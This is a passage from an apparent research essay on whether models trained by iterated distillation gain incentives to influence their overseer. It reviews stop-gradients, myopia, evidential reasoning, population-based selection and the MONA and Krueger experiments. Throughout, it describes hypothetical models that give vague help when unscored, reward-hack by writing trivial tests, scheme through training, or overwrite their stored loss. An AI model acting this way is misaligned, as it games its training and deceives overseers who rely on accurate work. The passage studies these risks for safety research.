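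A reader's comment on the post illustrates the difference with a network in which one part predicts the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and another predicts the eleventh, 89, which is the sum of the previous two. The first part could help the second by hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimal places of its answer. But training gives the second part the true value of 55, so the hidden digits never reach it and only make the first part's answer less accurate. If the second part instead received the first part's output, and gradients could pass through that output, training would push any parameters the two parts share toward passing hints. A stop-gradient on the output would remove that pressure.

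Developers can also put stop-gradients on the connections between earlier and later words, which makes a model myopic in the second sense. The post describes informal, preliminary experiments with four ordinary and four modified models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The modified models did almost as well at the smallest size but fell further behind at larger sizes, though the post gives no figures. Distillation doesn't need this stronger restriction, because preparing for later words doesn't by itself influence the model's targets.

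### An exception to credit sharing

Demski thought that supervised learning does not favour manipulation, because the parts of a network that make a later question easier are penalised for it, while any part that can answer the easier question shares the benefit. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Demski extended this argument to a predictor that averages many hypotheses, giving more weight to those that have predicted well.

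Suppose one hypothesis has 99 percent of the weight. Its vague cost estimates add 0.5 to its log loss each round, but they make the overseer's next verdict easy to predict. A rival with the other 1 percent gives accurate cost estimates and predicts the easy verdicts equally well. The rival's weight relative to the first hypothesis grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, every round. The first, manipulative hypothesis has 40 percent of the weight after ten rounds and less than half a percent after twenty. At some point it no longer has enough weight to make the combined estimates vague, and the manipulation stops.

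Demski noted an exception. Training might produce a *learned optimiser*, a part of the network that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal. It could both give the vague estimate and exploit the easier verdict, so it would receive all the credit. Other parts of the network could not easily take a share, because they would lack the information about its strategy that they would need to benefit from it.

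The exception is probably narrower under plain imitation than this suggests. A supervised update depends on the slope of the loss, not its level. When the model already matches an easy verdict, the slope is close to zero, so the update does little to strengthen whatever made the verdict easy. Whenever the developers score a cost question, the update pushes the model away from the vague answer, so training would work against a learned optimiser that gave up accuracy on scored questions.

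The trained model could have long-term goals and still give short-sighted answers throughout training. Demski pointed out that it could also be short-sighted but have goals quite unlike those its developers intended. One commenter added that a model that uses every channel of influence may be simpler than one that ignores some of them, and that learning methods tend to favour simple models. Demski agreed that manipulative models might therefore appear in practice, though they would eventually lose out if training worked against them.

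### A goal defined by the recorded loss

Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, objected that a model can be short-sighted and still change its target. Dai imagined a learned optimiser that aims for a low value in the memory location where the loss is stored. It would give good answers to a very wide range of questions, because a good answer is normally the easiest way to get a low loss. But if it understood the computer well enough, it might instead output a string that exploits a flaw in the software processing its answers, take over the machine, and overwrite the loss or the stored target.

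Such a model may care only about the present question, so myopia does not rule it out. A stop-gradient does not rule it out either, because the goal could develop entirely from questions the model answered well, without any update crediting the model for changing a target.

One participant in the discussion thought this very unlikely, arguing that learned optimisers will tend to have goals that are simple, quick to compute and easy to define in terms of their inputs. Animals, for example, evolved to avoid pain, which they can feel directly, and not to care about spreading their DNA, which they could not represent without a complex model of the world. A goal about a memory location similarly requires a detailed model of the computer. The participant expected tampering only from models already deceiving their developers, and treated that as a separate problem.

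The reply was that simpler goals would fit the data less well. With diverse enough training questions and long enough training, a model that pursues low recorded loss should eventually do better than one that pursues a rough substitute. Even on this view, training might produce a deceptive model first.

Another comment described how a good goal could turn into this one. A model might first aim for accurate answers, then learn that a certain memory location always holds the accurate answer, and gradually come to aim for the contents of that location. If training continued, labelling errors would reinforce the change, because the loss depends on the label even when the label is wrong.

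Distillation has errors of this kind. If the overseer makes a typing mistake, a model that predicts the stored text gets a lower loss than one that predicts what the overseer meant. Training therefore somewhat favours a goal that concerns the stored text. But predicting the stored text is a different goal from making that text match the model's answer, and the two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the model cannot alter the text.

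### Two models with the same training record

When several models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, the data *underspecify* the model. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, another post by Treutlein and Hudson, applies this idea to an AI that only makes predictions and was trained on past events. None of its predictions affected those events, so the data don't show whether it would take its own influence into account.

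When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank-run example, a model that reports its beliefs does not favour any of them, while one that maximises its expected score selects a more certain one. The post gives a reason to expect the first kind of model. Both must estimate the probabilities, but the second must also work out which report would score best, and that extra work has no benefit during training.

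Other candidate objectives have longer horizons. A model that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer would have an incentive to seek a rapid stream of easy ones, while a model that minimises its total error would have an incentive to avoid further questions. A model that judges its predictions in hindsight would try to make an earlier prediction come true if it later had a chance to affect the event. All these models would give the same answers about past events.

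Iterated distillation differs from this case because the model's help already affects the targets, but the same training data can still fit models that behave differently when they help. The developers score the current model's answers against the overseer's, but in a basic version of the method they do not score the frozen copy's help. Suppose the model can tell when it is helping and when it will be scored, perhaps because the overseer words subquestions differently from the questions in the training set. One model might give its best imitation of the overseer in both situations, while another might do so only when its answer will be scored and give short, vague replies when it is helping.

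Developers could not tell these two models apart using any stored target. In the earlier example, a blank reply to the cost question added 2 units of loss but made later targets 5 units easier. The second model makes later targets 5 units easier without adding the 2 units of loss. The update does not reinforce this behaviour, because it does not account for why the targets became easier, but it does not correct the behaviour either. If developers compared the finished models by their loss, they would choose the second.

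Including every subquestion in training therefore helps only if the model treats a subquestion the same way whether or not anyone will score the reply. Ordinary generalisation makes this likely for a model with no reason to distinguish the two cases. Treutlein and Hudson similarly think that a model trained on past data could learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without learning to choose them for their effects. But they warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training gave it the right incentives on every example.

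### Causal and evidential reasoners

Decision theory gives another way to describe which model a developer gets. A *causal* reasoner evaluates a choice by its effects, and holds everything else fixed. An *evidential* reasoner evaluates a choice by what it should expect to be true if it makes that choice, including things the choice does not cause. The two disagree when a reasoner faces a copy of itself, because its own choice is evidence of the copy's choice but does not cause it.

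A frozen copy creates this situation. Take the overseer who repeats the model's answer half the time and otherwise says "yes" with probability 0.6. The overseer has already consulted the copy, and the model in training, which is nearly identical to the copy, must predict the answer. If the model reasons causally, it treats the overseer's probability of "yes" as settled and tries to match it. If it is inclined to predict 1, it infers that the copy did the same and that the overseer's probability is 0.8, so 0.8 becomes the better prediction. But an inclination to predict 0.8 implies a probability of 0.7, and so on. Only 0.6 remains the best prediction given that the model is about to choose it. Philosophers call such a choice *ratifiable*, and Treutlein and Hudson show that the ratifiable predictions are the fixed points.

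An evidential reasoner instead treats its own prediction, p, as evidence of what the copy told the overseer. It expects a loss of 0.3 − 0.1p, so it predicts "yes" with certainty. This is the performatively optimal answer, which training on the full gradient would produce.

The causal reasoner reaches a fixed point only because it believes its output doesn't cause the overseer's answer. If the overseer were about to read its prediction, a causal reasoner that wanted a good score would account for this effect and predict 1 too. If it cared about its loss in the next round, it would also have a reason to influence that round, since its parameters will become the next frozen copy. Consequence-blindness therefore requires something stricter than causal reasoning. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* connects consequence-blindness with *lonely causal decision theory*, under which an agent treats all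 other agents' decisions, and its own future decisions, as independent of its current decision.

Evidential reasoning can also undo the benefits of caring only about the present question. Suppose that simplifying an answer adds 2 units of loss on that question, but the loss is 5 units lower if the frozen copy simplified its help in the same way, because the target is then easier to match. A myopic model that reasons causally expects simplifying to add 2 units of loss. If it reasons evidentially, it expects simplifying to reduce its loss by 3 units, because simplifying is evidence that the copy simplified too.

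*Underspecification of Oracle AI* expresses the hope that training produces causal reasoning by default, but notes that a smart evidential reasoner would act like a causal one on data its predictions never affected. In distillation, the update would push against the extra 2 units whenever the developers scored a simplified answer. Evidential reasoning is therefore more worrying in replies that nobody scores, because the model isn't penalized for simplifying them.

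### What imitation adds to short-sighted training

Myopic training is compatible with a great deal of long-term planning. Suppose an overseer rates each action as the model takes it, and M(s, a) is the rating for action a in situation s. Training with these ratings leads to the same choices as training a far-sighted agent on the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the weight on the next step. If the best available action always gets a rating of 10 and γ is 0.9, this reward is 10 − 9 = 1 at every step, and the far-sighted agent's discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which again comes to 10.

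If the overseer's ratings reflect how well each action will turn out in the long run, a model can earn high ratings by predicting long-run outcomes. The overseer may also still be open to manipulation. Suppose a model writes its report on the transit designs one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the report will continue, and an overseer who imagines a misleading argument in enough detail may find it convincing. The overseer would then reward the first step of a manipulative plan without having seen the rest.

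Imitation avoids part of this problem, because the overseer never rates the model's answer. Training favors a persuasive paragraph only if the overseer would have written it too. The model may still have to reason about long-term results to predict what the overseer will write, but no one judges its answer by those results.

The model may aim to match the overseer, or it may have adopted the overseer's goal. The data can partly separate the two. If the overseer has odd habits, such as always rounding costs up, an imitator will copy them, while a model that pursues only the best transit system has no reason to. But a model that pursues low loss over many rounds would also copy the habits, so this test does not detect the model most likely to simplify its help.

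*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested short-sighted training on a task where a model could make its own later work easier. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with the reward from the second, the model learned to write tests that all had the same output, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When the researchers credited each step only with its own reward and the overseer's approval of that step, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

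Like the blank reply to the cost question, the easy tests make a later task easier and less useful. The experiment is good evidence that the rule for assigning credit can determine whether a model learns this behaviour, but it had only two steps and used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem could return under short-sighted training if the approval depended on actual outcomes. They stress that their method removes a training incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model with a strong enough character of its own might still exploit its reward in ways that training never encouraged.

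### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did either would be a very poor imitation of a human, and better imitators are less likely to make such an error.

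Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, several of which involve a goal-seeking part inside the imitator that takes over its output. In one answer, they expect this part to believe that its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to, which ends when the network produces an output, because in all its experience its choices have affected nothing else. To believe that it could affect the outside world, it would need a more complicated picture, in which each choice it might make changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and nothing it has observed requires that picture.

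Their other main answer concerns a "schemer", a part of the network that behaves well during training only so that it can act freely later. To get through training, the network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. The schemer then only has to approve that part's output every time, which a fixed "yes" could do equally well. Training would tend to replace the schemer with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter are less confident in this answer because it depends on the network's design, and shared parameters complicate it.

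The first answer is weaker in iterated distillation than in ordinary imitation. The model's help changes the overseer's answers, which become training data, so the data may contain evidence that the model affects the world outside its own calculation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that the case for consequence-blindness partly breaks down once models train on text that models have influenced.

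The second answer applies better here. Cohen and Hutter compare the schemer to a network that can identify the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, the second skill decays as training on pictures repurposes the parameters the two skills share. A habit of giving vague replies only when nobody scores them might decay in the same way. But this would be a side effect of other training, and it might be slow, since no loss would penalize the habit directly.

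The main argument also has a gap, because the records of human behaviour describe people who never had the chance to take over the world. They give little evidence of what a person would do with that chance. Extinction is also a much more extreme outcome than the problem at issue here. An imitator that took over the world would be easy to tell from a human, but one that made its cost estimates slightly less detailed would not.

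Further training may also remove whatever safety imitation provides. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement-learning agents kept close to a purely predictive model by a KL penalty. They find that keeping an advanced agent close to a model that predicts a trusted person's behaviour does not reliably restrain it, even though keeping it close to the person's actual behaviour might have.

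### Copying a planner

A model that faithfully imitates its overseer will act with as much foresight as the overseer does. If the overseer chooses a transit design for its effects over thirty years, the model will recommend the same design, seemingly for the same reasons. A consequence-blind model that predicts a power-seeking person will also produce power-seeking actions, although they serve the person's aims and not the model's own. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues expect that a purely predictive model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would.

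This matters more in iterated amplification than in ordinary imitation because, after several rounds, the model imitates a person whose answer draws on thousands of simulated consultations. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever taken control of humanity, but this is less reassuring when the overseer may be able to do things no human has done. Such an overseer might write simpler answers so that the next model could learn them more easily. The model would then copy the simplification, even though its update has no influence term and it has no goal of its own.

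## How selection between training rounds can restore the incentive

A model can end up steering its overseer even if it doesn't aim to and no training update rewards it for doing so. Developers usually train several models, keep the ones that do well and build on them. If a model did well because its help made the overseer easier to match, keeping that model also keeps its tendency to give that kind of help.

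The *inner loop* of training updates one model's parameters, and the *outer loop* chooses among models, runs or settings by their results. A stop-gradient acts only on the inner loop. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search for the best learning algorithm can bypass the stop-gradient. If the search ranks algorithms by their total loss over a whole run, it will select those that optimise without one.

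### What selection needs

A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each learns from targets that its predecessor helped to produce. Choosing among lineages can restore the incentive to influence the overseer under three conditions:

1. The lineages differ in how their help affects the overseer.
2. Those differences persist from one round to the next.
3. The developers decide which lineages to continue by a loss that each lineage has influenced.

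The first condition is easy to meet, because runs differ in their random starting weights, data order and chance variation in the overseer's answers. The second depends on distillation. If every round of training removed a habit of giving vague cost estimates, choosing the vaguest lineage would have no lasting effect. The third, which the developers control most directly, depends on how they measure the loss.

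### Own targets and shared targets

The overseer in the earlier example repeats the model's answer half the time and otherwise says "yes" with probability 0.6. One lineage has reached a model that says "yes" with probability 0.7, and another has reached 0.5. The developers can score each lineage on its *own targets*, which the overseer wrote with that lineage's help, or on *shared targets*, a common set that no candidate influenced. Here the shared targets are "yes" 60 percent of the time.

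| Model's probability of "yes" | Loss on own targets | Loss on shared targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When each model is scored against its own targets, the model at 0.7 beats the model at 0.5, and a model that always outputs "yes" beats both. When all the models are scored against shared targets, the accurate model wins, and the models at 0.5 and 0.7 tie because each is off by 0.1.

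Noise can hide a difference this small. If the developers test the models at 0.5 and 0.7, each on 100 of its own targets, the model at 0.7 has the lower loss about 83 percent of the time. With 1,000 targets each, it almost always does.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) calls a model's loss on its own targets the *performative risk*. A low loss on data that a model has influenced may not carry over to people it has not influenced. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that affect a sample of people, the whole population, or both. In their worst case, the sample "deceptively fulfills" the predictions while the population does the opposite. The example here is milder, but the model that always says "yes" still has a loss of 0.20 with overseers who consulted it and 0.40 with overseers who did not.

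Scoring all candidates on the same targets is not enough if one of the candidates influenced those targets. Suppose the overseer copies three quarters of the answers instead of half, and the current model says "yes" with probability 0.8. The overseer then says "yes" 75 percent of the time. On those answers, the current model has a loss of 0.19, while a new model that says "yes" with probability 0.6, the overseer's own unaided rate, has a loss of 0.21. Developers who tested the new model on last month's data would reject it because it is closer to the overseer's own judgment.

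As a compromise, developers can score all the candidates on a single pool of the targets they influenced. If two lineages advise the half-listening overseer equally often, the one closer to 0.6 then always has the lower loss. A more predictable overseer helps both equally, so it gives neither an advantage.

Companies that compare recommendation algorithms have studied pooling in more detail. In an A/B test, some users get one algorithm and the rest get another, but both often learn from everyone's clicks. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) notes that the pooled data follow a different distribution from what either algorithm would produce alone. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in a test on a large recommender system that assigned whole countries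 to one algorithm or the other. The new algorithm promoted recent content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose viewing overlapped more with the countries given the new one engaged more with the promoted content.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that pooling data can reverse which of two algorithms looks better. A greedy algorithm always recommends whatever has done best so far, so it can get stuck on a poor option. Its losses grow in proportion to time when it runs alone, but stay below a constant when it shares data with a rival that tries other options, because the rival does the exploring and takes the resulting losses. Similarly, in distillation, a lineage that gives vague help could learn good answers from targets written with a rival's detailed help, and its scores would not show how little it contributes.

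Brennan and colleagues think an A/B test should include an algorithm's effect on its own future data and exclude its effect on its rival's. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data comes close to this, and amounts to scoring each one on its own targets. That makes sense for a recommender, because its effect on its users will be part of the result once the company adopts it. In distillation, the same scoring would include the effect that the stop-gradient leaves out of the update.

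### When gradient steps push back

Selecting models on their own targets favours the one at 0.7, but ordinary training moves both models towards 0.6. One round of retraining takes them to 0.65 and 0.55, and the difference between their losses falls from 0.02 to 0.01, then to 0.005 after another round. The outcome depends on how much the developers gain from each selection and how much of that gain training removes before the next one.

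Suppose that before each choice the developers have ten copies whose probabilities vary at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that they can measure each copy's loss exactly. Choosing the lowest loss on own targets means choosing the highest probability, which on average is about 0.031 above the middle of the group. If training then removes a share c of the distance from 0.6, the process settles where the two effects balance:

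distance from 0.6 = 0.031 / c

Complete retraining halves the distance, so c is 0.5 and the selected model settles at about 0.66. If the developers choose after every gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, c is 0.1 and the model settles at about 0.91. With 100 copies instead of ten, the settling points become 0.70 and 1. On shared targets, selection would instead favour the copy closest to 0.6, so it would work in the same direction as training.

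Training leaves some differences between models in place, such as differences on a circular question, where the overseer just repeats the model's reply. On average, training does not move a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.6 or one that gives it 0.9, but their losses on their own targets are 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. Developers who compare those losses will keep the more confident model, whether or not it is right.

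Help that the developers never grade is another case. The inner loop does not correct vague replies there, so even a weak preference for them in the outer loop could build up over many rounds.

### Learners that invest in easier data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop can reveal an incentive that the inner loop ignores. They built two simple tasks in which a learner can get better results later by accepting a worse result now. A learner passes if it optimizes only for the current step.

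Their main outer loop was *population-based training* (PBT), a method that trains many learners in parallel. After each *interval*, a fixed number of inner-loop steps, PBT ranks the learners and replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It then randomly changes the learners' settings, such as their learning rates. The copies include parameters as well as settings, so any behaviour that helped a learner survive passes directly to its copies. Each learner acted in its own copy of the task, and PBT ranked it by its result on the last step of the interval. In the terms used here, PBT scored every learner on its own targets.

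In the prediction task, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. It gets no other information, so the best prediction for both is zero. But whenever its prediction for the first number is above 0.5, the second number is exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number and removes the randomness from the second. If each number normally has a variance of 1, the expected loss per step falls from 2 to 1.25.

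The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The inner loop was a policy gradient that gave no weight to future rewards, so it was meant to produce constant defection. "Cooperation" here means giving up some reward now to get a higher reward later, much as a model would by giving its overseer a vague reply.

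Learners trained without PBT passed both tests almost every time. When Krueger and colleagues added PBT, the learners often failed, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. As the researchers had expected, failures were more common with larger populations (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals between PBT steps. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to act, and larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner for it to copy.

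In the prediction task, the number of learners matters because a larger group is more likely to include one whose prediction is high by chance. Suppose each step moves a learner's prediction a tenth of the way to the latest random number, which has a variance of 1. The prediction then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23 and is above 0.5 about 1.5 percent of the time. At any moment, a group of ten such learners will usually have none above 0.5, while a group of 1,000 will have about 15. If each step covers only a hundredth of the distance, the standard deviation is 0.07 and practically no learner exceeds 0.5 by chance. PBT also copies and changes the learning rate, so it can select settings that make high predictions more common.

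### Failure at an interval of one step

PBT produced failures even when the interval was a single step, so that the inner and outer loops both used only one reward at a time. A longer evaluation period in the outer loop than in the inner loop therefore cannot explain all of the failures.

Krueger and colleagues explain this by a correlation between a learner's successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier move raises its current reward. For a learner that cooperates with constant probability q, the expected reward is (q − 1)/2, which rises with q. PBT compares learners with different histories, so it credits the current policy with the benefit of the earlier move. An evidential reasoner chooses in the same way when it treats its own answer as evidence of what its frozen copy told the overseer.

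They work through an example with five learners that all cooperate and get 0. If one switches to defecting, it gets 0.5, and PBT copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the new defector gets 0.5 because it follows a cooperative move in its own copy of the task. The original defector follows its own defection and gets −0.5, so PBT replaces it with a copy of the new defector, which leaves two defectors. On the third step, both defectors follow a defection and get −0.5, while the three cooperators still get 0, so PBT begins to replace the defectors with cooperators.

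Two control experiments distinguished between the explanations. In one, a policy gradient replaced PBT as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon is sufficient to cause the failure. The other experiment had no outer loop. A Q-learning program with no weight on future rewards kept a running average of the reward for each move and chose the move with the higher average, except on 10 percent of steps, when it moved at random. It failed in three of the five runs shown in the main text and in ten of 30 runs overall.

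In the failed runs, the program cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, and its averages for the two moves stayed close together at around −0.07. This pattern can last because of how the moves are rewarded. When the program has been cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average is higher, the program defects several times in a row. Each defection after the first earns −0.5 because it follows another defection, so the average falls and the program goes back to cooperating. Runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3,000, showed the same pattern.

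The Q-learning result is more fragile than the PBT result. It appeared only when the researchers gave the program one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and set the initial "previous move" to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the program always learned to defect. The result still shows that a learner can fail with no outer loop and no concern for the future. In distillation, a learned estimate of how well vague answers do could go wrong in the same way if the frozen copy had usually been vague whenever the current model was, because the records would then associate vague answers with easy targets.

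### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, which is closer to a practical application. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the service puts one article at the top. When a user sees that article, users of the same type become more interested in its topic. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them. The network can therefore become more accurate by learning what its users like, by changing what they like, or by losing the users it predicts badly.

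The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without it, using the same random seeds and 20 learners in each trial. PBT ranked learners by accuracy every ten steps and copied only their parameters. Accuracy rose faster with PBT, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

Faster change alone is weak evidence, because a learner that improves faster might change its users faster as a side effect. So Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. They found that PBT caused less change than plain training below 60 percent accuracy and more above it, and they conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. This comparison is stronger evidence but not decisive, because changing the users can itself raise accuracy.

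The researchers built the effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that PBT can increase them. The results also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. The researchers suspect that the outer loop can exploit changes in interests only if they are gradual, since a sudden change forces the network to relearn its predictions.

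### Choices that developers make

Few developers of language models run an evolutionary algorithm on their overseers, but they make similar choices by hand. Tuning the settings is one. Suppose a setting w determines how much of the influence term the update keeps, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The discount setting in on-policy distillation works much like this. With the half-listening overseer, training settles where

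(p − 0.6) + w(0.5 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 0.6 for w = 0, p = 0.7 for w = 0.5, and p = 1 for w = 0.8. A developer who runs the whole loop separately for each value of w will score each model on its own targets. The losses are then 0.24, 0.23 and 0.20, so the developer will choose w = 0.8. On shared targets, the losses are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.40, and the developer would choose w = 0. An automatic search could switch the influence term back on without anyone deciding to remove the stop-gradient.

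Most settings affect the overseer less directly. The learning rate, for instance, mainly changes how quickly the model reaches 0.6. Tuning on one stored set of targets is also safer, because none of the trial models can have influenced it.

Developers also select *checkpoints*, versions of a model that they save during training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains models that drive vehicles in repeated rounds. Each round starts from the checkpoint that the developers kept from the previous round and produces new checkpoints for them to choose from. The next round therefore directly inherits all of the chosen model's parameters.

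Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss is fairly safe within a single round of iterated amplification. The checkpoints share the same targets, because a frozen copy of the model helped the overseer write them all before any of the new checkpoints existed. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore the one that best imitates those targets, even if an earlier model influenced them. Comparing checkpoints from different rounds is riskier, because each round has its own targets. For example, when retraining starts from p = 1, the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss is the least accurate. The same problem arises if each checkpoint assists the overseer for a while before the developers score it.

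Abandoning poor runs carries the greatest risk. Two teams, or one team with two sets of computers, may run the full loop for several rounds and then continue only the run with the better loss curve. Each run has its own overseer answers, so unless the developers arrange otherwise, they compare each run's loss on its own targets. All three conditions for selection are then met, because the runs have also had several rounds to diverge and the surviving run keeps all its parameters.

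Developers rarely look only at the loss, though. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats their testing, discarding and retraining of models as selection on top of gradient training. The essay examines which patterns of reasoning inside a model lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Checks that developers keep out of training can work against the incentives that training creates. For example, a developer who drops a run because its cost estimates are vague is selecting against the behaviour that a comparison of losses would favour.

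The essay also warns that such checks can favour a model that wants to pass them. The follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses the importance of such motives, so it matters why a selected model gives vague answers. A lineage may survive because it happened to learn a terse style, or because it was trying to simplify its overseer. The loss is the same either way, but the model that is only terse is much less likely to look for new ways to influence people.

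### Competing hypotheses

Selection can also happen inside a single predictor. Demski described one that uses Bayes' rule to weight many hypotheses by their past success. These hypotheses compete on pooled targets, so one that makes the overseer easier for all of them to predict gains little over the others.

In the *Partial Agency* sequence, Demski argues that this competition can favour worse behaviour, because Bayes' rule rewards a hypothesis for predicting better than its rivals, not for improving the predictor as a whole. If the hypotheses can write notes in a log that people read, one of them could use its notes to get people to do something that no other hypothesis expects. The combined prediction would be bad, but that hypothesis would have predicted the event well and would gain weight. Over time, hypotheses that make events as surprising as possible to all the others could take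 control of the predictor.

For example, suppose a hypothesis with 1 percent of the total weight gets the overseer to use an odd phrase. The hypothesis had assigned that phrase a probability of 0.9, while its rivals had assigned 0.09. Each time this works, its weight relative to theirs grows tenfold. Its share of the total rises to about 9 percent after one success, 50 percent after two, and 91 percent after three.

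Demski compares this to a species that evolves to extinction. A gene that poisoned the air for everyone, but harmed its carriers slightly less, could spread even as the population shrank. Prediction markets have a related problem, because a market on how long public figures will live pays most to someone who can cause an unexpected death.

One reader objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is only an event and cannot act. Demski replied that in a practical system each hypothesis could be a piece of code that does many things, and that a hypothesis "wants" an outcome only in the sense that hypotheses that bring it about tend to gain weight. Another reader asked whether a hypothesis would need a deliberate strategy. It might not, because a hypothesis that happened to write random text would predict that text best, which would be enough if the text became part of what the system had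 to predict. An overseer who copies phrases from the model's help into the target would meet that condition.

This makes pooled targets less safe than the half-listening example suggested. They remove the reward for making the overseer easier for all candidates to match, but can reward a candidate for help that makes the overseer easier for only that candidate to match. For example, if several language models advise the same overseer, the one whose wording the overseer tends to repeat has an advantage in predicting the result. Targets that no candidate influenced avoid both problems.

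It is less clear that the argument applies inside a neural network, because gradient descent gradually changes one set of parameters rather than reweighting a fixed list of hypotheses. Some researchers think that a large network works partly like a collection of smaller ones, and that training strengthens the most successful of them. If so, parts of the network might compete in a similar way, but Demski presents this as a loose analogy.

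### From small learners to large models

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues are good evidence that when a training method ignores a learner's influence on its data, adding a selection step can restore the incentive to use that influence without any change to the loss. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in iterated amplification. The learners had very few parameters, a single accidental change was enough to produce the behaviour that selection favoured, and no overseer was involved.

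The strength of selection also differs. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced PBT, found strong and consistent gains with 20 to 40 learners. A company training its largest models may be able to afford only a few complete runs, and it may choose among them only once, after many thousands of gradient steps. In the half-listening example, with the same variation and full retraining but three candidates instead of ten, the selected model settles at about 0.63 instead of 0.66. Even that small error would require more accurate loss measurements than developers could easily make.

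Other features of large models have the opposite effect. A general habit, such as leaving details out, affects thousands of questions at once, so its effect on the average loss is easier to detect than a shift on one question. Companies also make many smaller choices about data, settings and checkpoints, and later models inherit the results. The 60 percent threshold in the news simulation suggests that stronger learners may exploit the incentive more, although a threshold from a network with 100 hidden units is weak evidence of where one would lie for a language model.

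The results of the small experiments probably carry over best to behaviours that training does not discourage. In both tasks, the inner loop discouraged the behaviour at every step, but selection still often outweighed that pressure when populations were large and intervals were short. Training puts no such pressure on a vague reply that nobody grades, so much weaker selection might be enough to preserve it.

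## What happens when language models train repeatedly on their own outputs

Selection can restore the incentive to influence an overseer only if differences between lineages last across rounds and developers choose by results that each lineage has influenced. Krueger and colleagues tested this with very small learners. Other researchers have retrained much larger image and language models on their own outputs, but without an overseer who consults the model. Their studies show which behaviors survive retraining and what happens when someone chooses which outputs go into the next training set.

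A model can shape its successors even when nothing rewards it for doing so. If it uses a phrase slightly too often and the next model learns from its text, the phrase may become more common with every round. This is *drift*, the build-up of small errors when each model's outputs become the next model's training data. Drift is evidence that a model influences later targets, but not that it has an incentive to influence them.

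### Drift without selection

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied data sets that grow every round by m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the current model. The developers then train a new model on everything collected so far. Suppose that a newly trained model's bias, such as the share of people it labels as female, never differs from the bias of its training data by more than δ on average, and that more data does not make this error worse. Then the total change in bias, after any number of rounds, is at most

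(m + k)/m × δ

If the model supplies 80 percent of the new labels, the limit is five times the error of a single round.

The size of δ depends heavily on how the model turns its probabilities into answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of hospital staff in which nurses and doctors look alike, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the likelier label calls everyone a nurse. If adding photographs it has labeled doubles the data set, the share labeled "nurse" rises to 83 percent. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the share unchanged.

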